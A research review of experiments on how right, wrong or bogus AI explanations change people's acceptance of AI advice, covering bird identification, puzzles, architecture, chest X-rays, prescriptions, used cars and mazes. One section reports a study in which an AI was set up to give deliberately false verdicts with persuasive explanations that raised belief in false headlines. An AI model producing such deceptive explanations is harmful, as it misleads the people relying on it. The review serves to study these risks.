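Wrong photographs made people, especially non-experts, less likely to take correct advice, but wrong text had little effect. One likely reason is that the errors in the photographs were visible. In 90 per cent of the cases with correct advice and wrong photographs, the three pictures did not all show the same species, which even someone who knows nothing about warblers can see. A wrong colour in a single line of text is easier to miss. The researchers also varied the wording, from "this is definitely" to "this might be", and found no significant effect on how often people took correct advice.

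Doubting the AI because of a bad explanation was a mistake on these six birds, but it isn't always one. The researchers in this experiment had balanced the four combinations of right and wrong advice with right and wrong explanations, so a wrong explanation was just as likely to come with right advice as with wrong advice. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, poor explanations came more often with wrong advice. In such cases, a bad explanation is a useful warning, and the bird study will overstate the harm of doubting the AI because of one.

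The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer by itself. Participants' first answers show only how they did without any AI. Perhaps the answer alone would also have corrected 65 per cent of non-experts' mistakes, in which case the wrong photographs did no harm and the right ones helped a lot.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report the same number of participants, group sizes and switching rates in *Imperfections of XAI*, so their paper appears to reanalyse this experiment rather than repeat it. With a different statistical model, they again find that people took right advice more often when the explanation was right (p < .001), and that the effect was stronger for non-experts (p = .001). But explanation correctness had no significant effect on accuracy across all twelve birds. Right explanations also made people accept more of the wrong advice, which worked against the gain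 from accepting more of the right advice.

The 2025 paper also corrects the earlier one, which had swapped the accuracy figures for text and photographs. In the corrected version, non-experts who saw photographs named 49 per cent of the birds correctly when the explanation was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. For text, the figures were 49 and 43 per cent. Each figure combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

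The main addition is a questionnaire on whether participants prefer to think in words or in pictures. Wrong text reduced accuracy most among people who preferred words, from 63.5 to 51.0 per cent. This might be a real difference between people, but the paper tests 18 hypotheses on 136 participants, and some of its subgroups are small. Confirming the difference would require a new experiment.

### Logic puzzles

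A logic puzzle contains everything a reader needs to check the AI's reasoning. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 19 puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, along with scripted answers in a mock-up of ChatGPT. Thirteen answers were right, seven with a sound explanation and six with a misleading one that gave an irrelevant reason. In one puzzle, students had to find the odd word out. The AI correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when the right reason was that they were all names of flowers.

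Students did worse on the six puzzles with misleading explanations than on those with sound ones (p < .001). The effect was large. A random score from the puzzles with sound explanations would be higher than a random score from the others about 79 per cent of the time.

However, the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles. The researchers reply that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would mean that the true effect is even larger. That is a fair reply, but with only six puzzles against seven, one confusing puzzle could shift the result a lot. This experiment didn't have a group that received advice without explanations either. In a parallel experiment by the same team, people without AI got slightly more than half of the answers wrong, but this doesn't show how they would have done with the AI's answers alone.

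The paper calls its result the "XAI halo effect", meaning that a bad explanation lowers people's opinion of good advice. It also argues that the students never noticed anything wrong, because their confidence was not significantly lower with misleading explanations (p = .086). These two claims are hard to reconcile. The AI's advice was correct, so students who got the puzzle wrong must have rejected it, and at least some of them must have found the explanation unconvincing.

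Weaker students lost more than stronger ones (p = .04), although this compares only the top and bottom quarters of the class, five or six people each. A plausible explanation is that a strong student can dismiss the AI's bad reasoning and still solve the puzzle, while a weak student who rejects the AI's answer has to guess.

### Architectural styles, with an advice-only group

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on this question. Its 160 participants, recruited online in the United States, classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Few people know these styles well, so most participants had something to learn.

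Everyone first read a short description of the three styles and classified six buildings alone. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups of 40, which differed in the help they got with the next twelve buildings:

- no AI
- the AI's answer only
- the AI's answer with a right explanation
- the AI's answer with a wrong explanation

The AI's answer was always right. During the main task, participants could reopen the style descriptions to check the AI's output. Afterwards, all the groups classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words. Participants earned four pence for every correct answer.

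The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, each at most three sentences long. For the wrong ones, the researchers instructed it to give reasons that did not match its answer. For example, it might call a building Art Nouveau but point to features typical of Art Deco. These explanations are factually wrong, but the researchers did not test whether the correct or the wrong explanations were faithful to how GPT-4o recognised the building.

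| | No AI | Advice only | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with support | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, unaided | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

During the main task, people with wrong explanations did significantly worse than people with right ones (p = .021), but not significantly worse than people who saw only the advice (p = .293). Accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher with right explanations than with wrong ones. Accuracy with advice alone was in between, 4.6 points below right explanations and 1.9 points above wrong ones. Over twelve buildings, people made an average of 0.9 mistakes with right explanations, 1.5 with advice only and 1.7 with wrong explanations.

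Most of the gap, then, looks like a missing benefit rather than a harm. The paper, however, calls the lower performance compared with advice alone the "dark side" of explanations, although its test does not show that this difference is more than chance.

The paper also reports that people given wrong explanations overrode the AI most often, and describes this as a sign of over-reliance. But the AI was always correct, so overriding it was under-reliance. This result is consistent with the bird and puzzle studies, in which people given wrong explanations also rejected correct advice more often.

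### What people learned from wrong explanations

The unaided test was meant to detect the second kind of harm, in which people follow good advice but learn something false. Spitzer and colleagues named this the "misinformation effect", after psychological research in which false information distorted people's memories of an event they had seen.

The results of the unaided test resemble those of the main task. The group with wrong explanations scored 63.3 per cent, 9.2 points below the group with right explanations and 2.1 points below the advice-only group. The 2.1-point difference is far from significant (p = .356). The 9.2-point difference has a p-value of .085, which the researchers count as support for their hypothesis because they set the threshold at .1. Most studies in the field would use .05, which would make this result inconclusive.

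All three groups that had used the AI became less accurate without it, partly because they could no longer copy its answers. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points for people who had seen wrong explanations and by 22.5 points for people who had seen only the advice. If wrong explanations had taught people false rules for telling the styles apart, accuracy should have fallen noticeably more in the first group.

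People given wrong explanations also scored 11.7 points higher afterwards than people who had never had an AI (p = .025), in a regression that adjusts for factors such as trust and mental effort. Seeing twelve correctly labelled buildings is useful practice, and the wrong explanations evidently did not cancel out the benefit. The paper's claim that wrong explanations "impair" people's knowledge can therefore only mean that people learned less than they might have.

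Wrong explanations led to significantly worse results than no explanation only on the written descriptions, at 54.6 against 62.4 per cent (p = .046). This is also the measure most likely to show harm. Someone who has read several times that Art Nouveau buildings have Art Deco features may well repeat this when describing the style, yet still recognise an Art Nouveau building by its general look.

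This result warrants caution for several reasons. A language model graded the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 5. The test was one-sided, for harm only. This was legitimate because the researchers had registered that prediction in advance, but a two-sided test with the same correction would have given a p-value of about .09. The group given right explanations also scored slightly below the advice-only group on this measure. The wrong-explanation group did not differ significantly from people who had no AI (p = .241).

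The paper's headline claim is therefore too broad. The experiment shows that people do better with right explanations than with wrong ones while they are using the AI. It also gives some evidence that wrong explanations leave people with a worse account of the subject than advice alone does. It does not show that wrong explanations make people worse at the task than advice alone does, either while they are using the AI or afterwards.

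The experiment may also understate the problem. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the study, and a student who used such a system for a term would have far more time to absorb its mistakes. On the other hand, every explanation in the wrong-explanation group was wrong, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely in practice. Occasional errors from a system that is usually right might do more damage, because people would have less reason to suspect them.

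### Doctors and medical students

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested wrong explanations on eight hospital clinicians. Their AI recommends insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that contributed most to each dose, such as earlier blood glucose readings. In the main study, clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their average error, measured against doses set by a panel of three specialists, fell from 1.14 units of insulin to 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, although the clinicians' confidence rose.

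For ten cases, the researchers replaced the real explanations with faulty ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their contributions, so a factor might appear with another factor's effect, and experts checked that none of the resulting explanations made medical sense. According to the paper, the benefits of the explanations "were weakened and even reversed", particularly for the four junior clinicians.

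This is the only one of these experiments that showed practising clinicians scrambled explanations from a medical AI, but it is weak evidence of harm. The paper's text gives no figures or p-value for the result. The measure of benefit combines dose accuracy with confidence, so it could fall because clinicians chose worse doses or only because they felt less sure, which is a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation. The order of the steps was fixed, so clinicians always saw the explanations last. The AI's doses were also off by about one unit on average, so the test does not cleanly separate explanation errors from prediction errors.

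A larger randomised trial by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy among 111 medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with a control group. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence also did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers conclude that AI falsehoods harm such students more than correct explanations help them.

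The trial does not show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none, because its control group had no AI help rather than advice without an explanation. A commentary, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes three groups that each answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help from a language model, one had reliable help, and one had help that was "authoritative-but-flawed".

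It is also unclear from the trial's abstract whether the misleading explanations came with the correct answer, and they could easily have argued for a wrong one. If they did, accuracy may have dropped simply because students followed wrong advice. It is also puzzling that correct explanations did not help. Advice without explanations raised accuracy by 27 points in the architecture study, so medical students given the right answer should have improved. Perhaps the help did not name an answer, or the students did not trust it. Until that is clear, the trial is evidence that misleading AI help is dangerous for beginners, but it does not show how a wrong explanation affects them when the advice is right.

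### Bogus explanations in a Eurovision task

The explanations in most of these experiments were factually wrong. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but completely unfaithful, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. They asked 80 people whether ten old entries in the Eurovision Song Contest had come first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of each song and made their choices. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half of them also saw explanations.

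The researchers chose the predictions themselves instead of using a real model. The predictions disagreed with about half of each person's answers and were right exactly half of the time. For each explanation, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why. In one explanation, ChatGPT interpreted a line about it being too late as a sign of determination, and therefore of a winning song.

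Of the 40 people who saw the AI's bogus explanations, 7 switched to its answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw no explanations. People who saw explanations were also more sceptical that the AI could predict the next winner. This suggests that a bad explanation can make people more careful, the opposite of what critics of such explanations fear. But the people who saw explanations also gave the AI slightly higher scores on a trust questionnaire, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, though only 31 people filled it in.

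None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups switched 8 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them. They both switched 11 per cent of the time in the cases that matter most here, where the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. The groups also differed by chance before the AI appeared. People in the explanation group had taken longer over their first answers and got 70 per cent right, against 63 per cent in the other group, so they had better grounds for keeping them.

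The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of explanations, because people mostly ignored the advice. Hardly anyone changed an answer, with or without an explanation, perhaps because people had already committed to their answers.

### Are wrong explanations worse than none?

When the advice is right, these studies show fairly consistently that people do better with right explanations than with wrong ones, but they do not establish that wrong explanations are worse than none. The studies of birds and puzzles don't allow that comparison, and the trial with medical students compares wrong explanations with no AI. The insulin study recorded what clinicians chose after seeing only the dose, but its faulty explanations covered just ten cases. The studies of buildings and songs do allow the comparison, and neither found a significant difference in what people decided.

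In the architecture study, wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 1.9 points compared with advice alone, but the reported test results imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 5. For the unaided test afterwards, the interval runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 9. Each person classified only six buildings in that test, so one lucky guess raised a person's score by 17 points. These results are consistent with no harm, but also with a harm as large as the 4.6-point benefit of right explanations.

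Unlike the lender's customer, participants in these experiments did not have to act on the reason itself. They only had to pick a label, and they could get it right by copying the AI's. Describing architectural styles came closest to requiring this, because participants could not copy the descriptions from the AI's answers, and wrong explanations did worst on that task.

Larger experiments could settle the narrower question about accuracy. If wrong explanations actually lower accuracy by 1.9 points, a study like the one on architecture would need about 1,000 people in each group, rather than 40, to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

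## Explanations attached to wrong advice

A person who receives wrong advice from an AI can still avoid a bad decision by overruling it. Adding an explanation to the advice could make that easier, by exposing the advice's weak grounds, or harder, by making it look well founded. The architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues could not show which happens, because its AI never gave wrong advice.

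Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people spot bad advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes over-reliance as the most common mistake in experiments on AI-assisted decisions, and notes that earlier studies had not shown that explanations reduce it. It argues that the effect of explanations depends on how much effort it takes to check the advice.

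A real system is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so its explanations have two effects to weigh against each other. Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is right. If explanations raise people's accuracy by G points in those cases and lower it by L points in the others, the overall change is

pG − (1 − p)L

and explanations pay off when p is above L / (G + L), the break-even point. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the AI more often will have a positive G and a positive L. It will still raise overall accuracy if the AI is right often enough, even though nobody has become any better at spotting its errors.

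### Chest X-rays with text, heatmaps or both

The chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues had 85 participants, all doctors or medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 images, 20 with the AI's advice alone and 20 each with an added heatmap, a text explanation or both. The AI suggested one finding per image, and participants answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that the advice was right 70 per cent of the time, as judged by the three radiologists who also rated the explanations. The same network produced all the advice, but the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model so that a bad experience with heatmaps would not affect how they treated the texts.

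Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, people who saw only a text explanation did worse than people who saw a heatmap (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3 points). The paper's clearest comparison with advice alone covers only the better-rated half of the explanations. When the AI was wrong but the text contained a lot of correct information, participants were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

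The researchers call this case misleading. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung), and the radiologists rated its explanation highly. This is possible because one shadow can fit several diseases. The study's instructions give the example of shadows at the base of both lungs, which could be atelectasis (a partial collapse) or pneumonia. An explanation can describe the position and size of such shadows correctly but attribute them to the wrong disease. Checking the explanation against the scan can then backfire, because a careful doctor will find that the description matches and may well take this as support for the diagnosis.

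The paper also gives examples of the other three cases. In the revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, and its poor explanation helped clinicians notice the mistake. In the confusing case, it correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), but its poor explanations made clinicians less accurate than advice alone did. In the convincing case, it correctly identified pneumonia with a good explanation, which led to high accuracy.

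For most comparisons, the paper merges these cases into pairs by whether the quality of the explanation matches that of the advice. The table shows the difference in accuracy compared with advice alone, in percentage points.

| | Heatmap | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality matches (revealing or convincing) | +1.8 | −0.8 | +6.3 |
| Quality does not match (misleading or confusing) | −4.9 | no clear effect | −3.9 |

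The 1.8 and the 0.8 follow from the paper's comparisons between explanation types, though the paper does not state them. It gives the gain from seeing both as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another. The loss of 3.9 points is not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

Text looks harmless in the bottom row only because it has opposite effects in the two cases. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time when they saw a text, against an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. The extra agreement hurts when a good text accompanies wrong advice but helps when a poor text accompanies right advice, where accuracy was 6.6 points higher with a text than with a heatmap. Participants seem to have treated a flawed heatmap as a warning and a flawed text as more or less normal. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heatmaps with less correct information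 as more useful, but their ratings of texts showed no such pattern.

Participants nevertheless liked the texts best. They estimated that the model was on average 17 per cent less accurate with heatmaps than with texts, although it was the same model. A hospital that let its staff choose would probably end up with the format that did worst when the AI was wrong. Participants took about 43 seconds per image with a text and 36 without any explanation, but they did not give poor explanations extra scrutiny, as the quality of the explanation made no significant difference to the time.

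The evidence for each effect is not very strong, because the researchers made many comparisons and some effects lose significance after a correction for this. They report that the benefit of seeing both a text and a heatmap of matching quality remains significant. The 10.1 per cent figure suggests that good texts can persuade people to accept wrong diagnoses, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

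### How accurate advice must be before explanations help

We can calculate the break-even point from a larger experiment, reported in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 questions each about which of five drugs to prescribe. The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4 per cent of the questions in the test bank. Working alone, the students got 61.7 per cent right on ten similar questions. The researchers randomly assigned whether a student's advice came with an explanation. A typical explanation covered the patient's history and blood results and the case for the recommended drug.

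Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs both before and after seeing the advice. "Accuracy" in this study is the share they gave to the right drug, so it measures belief rather than the number of correct prescriptions.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The break-even point is therefore 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy was well above that, at 73 per cent, and explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. The break-even estimate is rough, but even the most and least favourable ends of the two 95 per cent confidence intervals give a range of 19 to 62 per cent, which is still below GPT-4o's accuracy. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 in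 its abstract, which would put the break-even point at 52 per cent. However, the results table in that draft has the same 6.3 and 4.9 as the later version.

Even when an AI's accuracy is above the average break-even point, its explanations can do a lot of harm to students whose first choice was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, an explanation cut the share these students gave to the right drug from 35.7 to 21.3 per cent. When the advice was right, an explanation added only 0.6 points, because they were already almost certain. Their break-even point is therefore 14.4 / (0.6 + 14.4), or 96 per cent. For students whose first choice was wrong, it is about 9 per cent, because explanations of right advice helped them by 13.9 points and they had little left to lose when the AI was also wrong. Each break-even point refers to the AI's accuracy on the questions that group faced, which may differ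 from 73 per cent.

The wrong advice itself caused most of the harm. According to Khanna and colleagues, students who began with the right answer assigned it 79.9 per cent before seeing the wrong advice. The advice alone lowered that figure by about 44 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 14.

The break-even calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If a point of accuracy lost to wrong advice does k times as much harm as a point gained from right advice does good, the break-even point becomes kL / (G + kL). At GPT-4o's accuracy, explanations then do more harm than good once k exceeds about 3.5. A value that high is plausible in medicine, where a wrong drug may be merely second best or may be dangerous for that patient. The paper's estimate that explanations for every AI-assisted diagnosis would be worth $1.82 billion a year ignores this difference, because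 it assumes a flat $11,000 per error.

Khanna and colleagues explain their result with a model of persuasion. A student who updated her beliefs perfectly would weigh the AI's recommendation by its known accuracy. In the model, an explanation e multiplies that weight by exp(λq(e)), where q(e) is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily the student is swayed. They assume that q is the same on average for right and wrong advice, because a language model writes equally fluently in both cases. This assumption is plausible, but they did not test it in the experiment.

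The students' answers only partly fit the model. The researchers inferred how accurate each student thought the AI was from how far the student's beliefs shifted. For wrong advice, the average inferred accuracy was 75.8 per cent without an explanation and 79.2 per cent with one. For right advice, it was 83.9 and 88.2 per cent. So students gave wrong advice less weight than right advice in both conditions, and explanations increased the weight of each by roughly the same amount. Explanations of wrong advice also made students surer of wrong answers, raising their confidence from 0.84 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.2 means no idea and 1 means certainty.

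Half of the students saw the AI's top two drugs with a percentage for each, such as 70 and 30, instead of a single recommendation. The researchers expected the percentages to protect students from wrong advice, and concluded that they made explanations more harmful, because the loss was 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without. But the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance. The percentages also seem to have helped somewhat. After wrong advice, students who saw percentages and an explanation gave the right drug 11.6 per cent, slightly more than the 10.4 per cent from students who saw a single recommendation and no explanation.

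### Income, exam results and used cars

Medical students might defer to an AI because they are still learning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people on questions that ordinary adults know something about. Participants read short profiles and judged whether a person earned above a certain income, or whether a pupil had passed a course. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The predictions were about 70 per cent accurate, slightly more for income and slightly less for pupils. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

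None of the texts significantly changed accuracy (p = .44), although people followed the AI more often with the neutral text than with the prediction alone (p = .03). Since the AI was usually right, following it more often should have improved their accuracy, unless the increase came disproportionately when it was wrong. In the researchers' exploratory analysis, the texts increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, which may explain why accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers report no significance test for this comparison, so the explanation is tentative.

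People followed the extremely persuasive texts, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, less than the neutral ones. Only the neutral text clearly raised reliance, so removing persuasive language from an explanation does not remove the risk that people will rely on wrong advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a more favourable balance. Their 240 participants, all with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent (p = .007). Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, but the change was not significant (p = .515). By the formula above, the overall gain is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points, which matches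 the observed improvement.

The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people judge which advice to accept, because they found no significant difference between the effect on right advice and the effect on wrong advice. Each person saw only four cars with wrong advice, so the estimate for those is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points in the rejection of wrong advice to a rise of about 4.

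The same experiment also tested showing some participants what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, in addition to its overall advice. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, and rejection of wrong advice fell significantly, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent (p = .040). The change came from cars on which the two separate conclusions agreed. Participants took the agreement as a sign that the advice was right. This was a reasonable inference from accurate information, but it did not hold here because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the conclusions agreed or conflicted. When the conclusions conflicted, participants did not use the conflict as a warning.

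### Screening early-stage innovations

The strongest claim that explanations are worse than advice alone comes from a field experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, either without AI, with an AI's recommendations, or with recommendations and a written explanation. The conference paper suggests that the explanations may have made evaluators more likely to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

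*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a press report on a newer version of the research, quotes its finding that recommendations without explanations improved the quality of decisions, while those with explanations did not. The evaluators were judging real submissions to a social innovation challenge run through MIT Solve. They complied more with the explained recommendations, especially when the AI recommended rejection, so they turned down more of the ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think that evaluators relied on the explanations instead of doing their own checking.

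These results fit the risk in the X-ray study, where a good text made wrong advice harder to reject. But an idea counts as wrongly rejected if the expert panel would have kept it, and nobody yet knows whether the panel was right. The results also do not show that bare recommendations beat explained ones. Even if only the bare ones beat no AI, the two effects could be close together on either side of the significance threshold. The rise in wrongful rejections is better evidence of harm because it identifies the decisions that got worse. Wrongful rejections may also be harder to correct, since a rejected proposal may never get another look, while one wrongly advanced will be reviewed again at the next stage.

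### Following too much or at the wrong times

People could lose accuracy by following the AI too often overall or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) tries to separate these two causes by reanalysing an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In that experiment, explanations had raised performance when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with no detectable net gain, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance.

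The reanalysis compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It confirms that people relied on the AI too much, but finds that this explains little of the gap between their performance and the ideal. Most of the gap probably came from poor judgement about when to follow the AI. If so, telling people to trust the AI less would not help much, because they would reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Explanations have the opposite effect, leading people to accept more of both.

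Explanations might also help people recognize when they are likely to be wrong, even if they do not improve accuracy. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that gave primary care doctors and non-experts an AI's predictions about images of skin disease. Digital Health Insights reports that adding text explanations to the predictions did not significantly improve the doctors' accuracy, but that their confidence better matched whether they were correct. The medical students in the prescription experiment, by contrast, became more confident in wrong answers. The doctors' greater knowledge may explain the difference, but this is only a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways. Better-matched confidence is useful if doctors act on it, for example by referring patients they are unsure about.

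### Explanations written to deceive

In all of these experiments, the AI's explanation supported advice the model had actually produced. A language model can also generate arguments for a claim its operator knows is false. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with news headlines. Participants rated how much they believed a headline, saw an AI's verdict on it, and rated it again. Some of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some came with an explanation.

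Danry and colleagues found that false verdicts did more to raise belief in false headlines, and to lower belief in true ones, when they came with an explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite the study as evidence that adversarial explanations can persuade more than no explanation or an accurate one. Danry's result shows that an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, but only in the case of an AI set up to mislead. Such an AI can use whichever argument works best, whereas a diagnostic model that errs unintentionally gives whatever explanation its method produces. The X-ray study showed that this explanation is often poor enough to reveal the error. Danry and colleagues also found that explanations with invalid logic were less persuasive, so readers had some ability to resist them.

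### An accurate heatmap that did not rescue doctors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations expose bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models advising them were deliberately biased. One diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

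Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The biased models' predictions lowered it by 11.3 points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps. The 2.3-point difference in favour of heatmaps was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps also helped little with the unbiased models, whose predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points alone and by 4.4 points with heatmaps.

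The heatmaps in this experiment accurately showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, like the heatmap that highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate explanation of bad advice can leave people almost as badly off as the advice alone. It does not show whether wrong explanations are worse than none. A heatmap over the wrong part of the chest warns clinicians only if they ask why the model relied on that area and are then willing to reject a diagnosis that may still seem reasonable.

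## When readers notice that an explanation or its advice is wrong

An error in an explanation can alert people to bad advice only if they look for it, and looking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues treat over-reliance as a choice about that effort. People can put effort into the task, by doing it alone or by checking the AI's advice, or they can accept the advice without checking. They check when the benefit seems to outweigh the effort.

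As a simplification, suppose the advice is wrong with probability q, a check catches an error with probability d, and catching one is worth b. Checking then pays off when

q × d × b > c

where c is the cost of the effort. If the AI errs one time in five and a perfect check could save 50 cents, it is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If it could save only one cent, hardly anyone should bother. An explanation can encourage checking by lowering c or raising d. But it can also discourage checking, by making the advice look less likely to be wrong than it is.

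### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits the starting point led to, and an AI suggested an exit, correctly for 80 per cent of the mazes. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

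The drawn path did not detectably change over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people could easily solve themselves. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), because following a line is much quicker than searching. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find a clear one.

In the second experiment, participants got the path as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list had the same route and the same error, but people had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The researchers then made the error easier to see by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, paying people 50 cents instead of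 one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

These experiments are good evidence that effort matters, since the researchers changed the effort and the reward directly. But mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a line through a wall, which anyone can recognise.

### Explanations that let readers verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that a person with an AI does better than either would alone. The paper compares solving a maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

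Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. All five results where it did showed complementary performance. Of the 24 where it did not, 21 showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but people achieved it just as well with the AI's advice and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have made the pattern look clearer than it is.

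Highlighting can pass or fail this test. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may call the film terrible elsewhere.

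A heatmap on an X-ray, like the highlight in the film review, shows where the model looked but not whether its answer is right. A doctor who sees a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is pneumonia. A highlight outside the lung is more informative because it suggests that the model may be wrong, but Fok and Weld give two reasons why such warnings rarely help. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look credible, so most errors produce no warning. And a bad reason does not prove that the answer is wrong, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch. This may be why even accurate heatmaps barely helped clinicians who received biased advice in the *JAMA* experiment.

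People sometimes have to act on advice that they cannot yet verify. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on those records could help the loan officer predict which applicant will default.

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. If an explanation proves that the answer is right, it doesn't matter whether the model reached it by the same reasoning. They limit this claim to people deciding whether to take advice, so it does not cover an auditor or the lender's customer, who acts on the reason itself.

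Better wording does not give readers the information they need to check an explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite the reasons given for answers to maths and factual questions. They then measured how well other language models could tell right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. Making the text simpler, more structured or more professional had no consistent effect. Adding the results of a fact-check by a stronger model raised the scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09. In a small test, 19 students judged maths answers correctly 83.6 per cent of the time without reasons and 80.9 per cent with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152.

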